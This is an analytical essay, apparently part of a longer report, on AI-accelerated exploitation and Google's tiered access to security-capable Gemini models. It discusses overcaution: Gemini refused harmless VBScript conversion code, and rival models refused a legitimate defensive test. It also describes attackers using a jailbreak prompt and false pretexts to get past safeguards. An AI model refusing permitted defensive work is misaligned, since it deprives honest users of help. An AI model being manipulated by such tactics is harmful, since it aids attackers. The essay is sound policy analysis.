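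This method makes the delays for recent years look shorter than they are. In May 2026, a flaw disclosed that January could have a delay of about four months at most, while one from 2020 could have a delay of six years. If attackers first exploit some of the flaws disclosed in 2026 in 2028, the average for 2026 will rise. The May figure is also based on only 44 flaws.

The dates can also mislead, because a flaw may become public well before its catalogue entry appears, which can make an ordinary flaw look like a zero-day, as Jericho (2026) points out in *Zero Day Clock*. The site counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while Google counted 78 and VulnDB, the commercial database Jericho works on, had 89. Records of exploitation were also sparse before the US agency CISA started its list in November 2021, so the recorded delays for older flaws may be too long. Jericho thinks the chart mostly reflects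 skewed data, but concedes that this is nearly impossible to prove without the raw data.

Still, attacks do seem to have become faster. Flashpoint, the company behind VulnDB, found that time to exploit fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate*. Penligent cites medians of 80 days from VulnCheck for the first half of 2026 and five days from Rapid7 for 2025, and explains that the companies count different flaws and use different evidence of exploitation. The trend toward faster attacks is much better supported than the figure of 1.6 days.

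AI can't explain most of the fall in Zero Day Clock's median, which had already dropped from 231 days to 5.3 for flaws numbered in 2023. In 2024, GTIG still saw government hackers using Gemini mainly for research and routine coding.

AI is a more plausible cause of the rise in exploited flaws in 2026. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. Zero-days rose from eight to 11 a month, so exploited flaws that were already public rose from about 2.5 to seven. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks it "possible" that attackers are using AI to analyse patches and announcements, but these counts can't show that. Zero-days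 also jumped to 22 in August, but one month is too little to establish a trend.

### Who gains from faster attacks?

John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, says most attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale. This favours Google's argument, because defenders can fix known flaws, and software that automates the work should help them do it. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that GTIG saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Defenders who know which systems are exposed can therefore fix the dangerous flaws first, rather than everything at once.

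Attackers' AI tools also often fail. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and GTIG thinks AI probably wrote them. The automated tools leave conspicuous traces for security teams to find, though Google expects the tools to become harder to detect.

But an attacker loses very little when an attempt fails. Someone who tries a hundred exploits needs only one to work, which is the Defender's Dilemma again. Epp writes on Zero Day Clock that "Offense has the cheapest verifier". An attacker finds out at once whether an exploit has worked, while a defender has to check that a patch hasn't broken anything else.

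Attackers' speed hurts the many organisations that patch slowly. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* tracked 52 prominent flaws and found that organisations fixed 88% of them more slowly than attackers exploited them. Attackers had exploits for half of the flaws before public disclosure, so faster patching alone couldn't have closed the gap. Qualys sells tools for managing vulnerabilities and chose prominent cases, so the 88% shouldn't be applied to flaws in general.

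Defenders' own discoveries add to the workload. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. GTIG saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week. Google calls such cases an early indicator, not an established trend, but they support the worry that finding flaws can hurt organisations that patch slowly.

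Cheap automation may also bring in new attackers. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that AI makes it cheaper for small criminal groups to do work for which they might once have needed a specialist. He thinks well-resourced government hackers still have an advantage in long, sophisticated operations.

Google expects attackers to use AI to find and exploit new flaws while defenders are still hardening existing software. Hultquist warns that security teams will have to use more automated defences to keep up. Google sells such defences, but the warning is reasonable if attackers need only days to turn a patch into an exploit.

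## How freely do Google's models answer security requests, and does the argument say they should?

The models behind these automated defences can also write exploits, so Google has to decide who may use them and for what. The hard cases are dual-use requests, whose answers would help both defenders and attackers. For example, clients pay penetration testers to attack their systems and find weaknesses, and these testers often need the same exploits as criminals. A model's permissiveness is how readily it answers dual-use requests.

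Google's claim that defenders gain more from AI could support two different policies. Under open access, models would answer nearly everyone, on the theory that defenders make better use of the same model, so each extra answer helps defence more than offence. Under tiered access, Google would try to create an advantage for defenders by giving the strongest tools to those whose identity and purpose it has checked, and a more limited version to everyone else.

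### Access in the 2024 roadmap

In its 2024 policy report, Google leaned towards tiered access. An appendix sets out a roadmap for reversing the Defender's Dilemma. It describes a future in which attackers have worse access to AI than defenders, struggle to acquire computing power, and find guardrails on the resources open to everyone. Google wanted to control access to the data and computing power needed to train advanced AI. It also suggested sanctions to keep the most advanced technology from hostile states, and research into AI that could "authenticate good actors".

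The same report warns governments not to "tie the hands of defenders". The two positions are compatible if the restrictions affect only attackers, but that requires a way to tell attackers from defenders. In 2024 Google offered none beyond the line about research.

Tiered access could help small organisations too, even though Google's hope of putting an AI security expert in each of them seems to favour open access. An accounting firm that gets its protection through its browser has little use for a model that writes exploits, but it could benefit if the companies with the strong models make the software it runs.

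By 2026 Google was also supporting a framework for secure access to frontier models (the most capable ones) and restricting access to some of its own.

### What anyone may ask Gemini

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (December 2024) forbids people to use the company's models for phishing, malware or disrupting other people's systems, or to get around safety filters. Google may make exceptions for purposes such as education or science, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. The guidelines for the Gemini app add a general rule against output that enables dangerous activities.

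Rules this broad do not settle most dual-use requests. For example, the same code may be used to break into a server legitimately, as part of an authorised test, or criminally, without the owner's permission.

Google's January 2025 study of government-backed hackers gives some idea of which requests Gemini answered. Gemini helped the hackers with ordinary coding and answered questions about publicly known vulnerabilities, but it declined explicitly malicious tasks, such as helping with code to steal data from Chrome.

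In a less clear-cut case, a hacker pasted in a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards, and asked for code that converts data from one text encoding to another. Gemini wrote the code in Python but then refused to write it in VBScript, a scripting language that often turns up in Windows malware. The conversion is harmless in either language. A refusal like this does little to stop an attacker, who can translate a few lines by hand, and it would annoy an honest administrator.

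A deeper problem is that a developer can't always tell from a prompt what the user intends. An Iranian group asked Gemini for material to train a red team, and a corporate security trainer could have sent the same prompt. Google knew the request came from hackers because it had linked the account to a group it was already tracking. Asking users why they want the material doesn't solve this, since some attackers later gave Gemini false reasons for their requests. When the purpose isn't clear from the prompt, a developer has to judge either how much harm the answer could do or who is asking.

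### The cyber threshold

Google judges the potential harm of a whole model under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April 2026. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds protections. A model reaches the cyber level if its help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

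Google also sets a lower alert threshold to warn it that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses this threshold, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the model reaches the critical level, Google may release it only after an internal review of a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Possible safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, acting against accounts and verifying users.

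This process deals with severe harm. The framework has an additional level for significant but less than severe harm from chemical and biological weapons. It has no equivalent for cyber attacks, so helping a petty criminal break into one small firm would probably fall under the general usage rules.

The framework is more permissive than the threshold alone suggests, partly because Google may take into account what other public models can already do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. That is sensible for one company deciding alone, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google warns that some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

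The other provision concerns theft. Google accepts that well-resourced governments might want to steal a model that is good at cyber attacks, and that a thief may be able to remove its safeguards. Yet it recommends only moderately strong security for such a model, partly because automated defence and "social adaptation" could limit the damage. Google's own safety rules therefore rely partly on the argument that defenders have the advantage. That is a weak basis for them while many organisations still take months to install a patch, because a stolen model would endanger those organisations immediately.

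ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis of a document Google published in February 2026, reports that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks at the time. Google therefore already had a model close enough to the critical level to need a response plan before it released the Gemini 4 models that autumn.

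### Who gets the stronger models

In 2025, Google gave only selected researchers and organisations early access to Sec-Gemini, its experimental security model. In July 2026 it restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, the specialised model it had tested on Chrome's code, to governments and trusted partners. Google DeepMind (2026) gave the "dual-use nature of this technology" as the reason and said the limits would give defenders a head start. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) pointed out that Google hadn't published its selection criteria.

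On 2 September Google turned this into a standing scheme, the Fairwind Program, which is restricted and has more than 650 partners. Flynn writes that priority goes to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others depend on. Early access gives them what he calls an "adaptation window", time to secure their systems before attackers have similar tools.

Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, organisations apply for access through their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks their security history and record of ethical conduct. Only their internal security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams may use the model. Permitted dual-use work includes authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and malware analysis, all for defence or academic research.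 Partners must track which employees use the model and require logins that resist phishing, and they may not share or resell access.

The login rule matters because criminals already steal access to paid AI services. Vetting an organisation achieves little if an attacker can then take over one of its accounts.

In October Google went further and gave this group of trusted defenders its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers would have to wait (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). The restricted launch doesn't prove that Argon had reached the critical level, since Google can be stricter than its framework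 requires.

Google followed the same pattern with Gemini 4 Carbon on 29 October. Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of work on vulnerabilities, and Google says it beat rival models (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). Google added safeguards to the model and again gave defenders access first (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing*).

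Google offers vetted access to security professionals, but mainly to those who work for a suitable organisation. A freelance penetration tester has no obvious way to get it, and a hospital in the programme couldn't lend its access to an outside tester because of the ban on sharing.

Google's rivals have done more to accommodate individuals. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, let individual users verify their identity and companies apply for whole teams. In April Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, but that month it also opened a Cyber Verification Program, and professionals could apply if their work included penetration testing or vulnerability research.

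Defenders outside Fairwind can still use CodeMender with publicly available models if they are Google Cloud customers. Google also funds hands-on help for organisations with no security staff. Flynn cites $36 million for 35 cyber clinics, which have helped more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and local utilities for free. This probably does more for a rural school district than access to Argon would, since somebody has to install the fixes.

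### How often does Gemini refuse honest requests?

There is little public evidence on how freely Google's models answer security requests. No well-known independent test compares current Gemini, Claude and GPT models on the same legitimate security tasks and reports how often each refuses. Google's optimism about defenders doesn't show that its models answer freely, because a company can believe AI favours defence and still release a cautious chatbot.

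Google excluded later rival models from its own Chrome test because they refused the task, which shows that rivals' safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. The test doesn't show whether the Gemini that anyone can use is more permissive, because Google tested a specialised model that it gives only to vetted partners.

Penetration testers' complaints also can't establish how freely Google's models answer security requests. People are more likely to post about a refusal than a routine answer, and they rarely try the same prompt on several models. An old complaint may also no longer apply if the model's filters have changed.

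Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on how well the safeguards cover cyber misuse and withstand jailbreaks. Such tests matter, but a model that refused every security question would do very well on them. To find out how much the safeguards hinder defenders, a tester would also have to send legitimate requests and check whether the answers were useful, since a model can agree to help and then leave out the essential step. The tester would need to send these requests to the public and vetted versions separately, with and without proof that the work was authorised.

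### Should the answers be looser?

Attackers are probably a small minority of the people who ask security questions, so refusals mostly affect honest users. Suppose a share *p* of the people who send a certain request are attackers. Let *H* be the extra harm an attacker would do with the answer, and *C* the harm a refusal does to an honest user. Refusing is worthwhile only if *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If one sender in 100 is an attacker, *H* has to be more than 99 times *C*.

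Answering a question about a well-known vulnerability almost certainly doesn't help an attacker much, because the attacker can look up the answer, but supplying a working exploit against hospital software that nobody has patched easily could. Open access therefore makes sense for ordinary security questions, even if attackers ask some of them. It makes much less sense for the most capable models, which can do all of an attacker's work.

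Vetting lowers *p*, so Google can reasonably remove guardrails for a national cyber authority and keep them for an anonymous account. This is a better argument for Fairwind than the claim that defenders gain more from AI overall, because it would hold even if attackers gained more.

Those who want looser rules reply that attackers will use another model. The obvious alternative is an open-weight model, because anyone can download one and run it privately, where its developer can't monitor them or cut them off. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks. If so, Google's restrictions delay attackers' access to similar abilities by roughly half a year, or less if a rival company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

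But honest testers can download the same open-weight models, so a refusal hinders them less too. Attackers evidently still see some value in the leading commercial models, since the people behind exploit_agent used them and other criminals have stolen access to them. The provider of a commercial service can at least watch for suspicious activity and close the account.

A half-year head start also helps where patches reach users quickly, as they do with Chrome, because developers could remove many flaws before attackers find them. It helps much less at a factory whose supplier takes months to pass on an update, and the patches that vetted defenders publish in the meantime can even put the factory at greater risk.

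On balance, the case for tiered access is stronger than the case for answering everyone, at least for models that can find and exploit new flaws. Google's policy is roughly right, but its scheme favours large organisations, while its original argument was about small ones. Many small organisations have no security team to enrol, and an outside tester may be the only expert they hire. Google could bring the scheme closer to its argument by letting independent testers apply, provided it checks their identity and they prove they have a client's permission.
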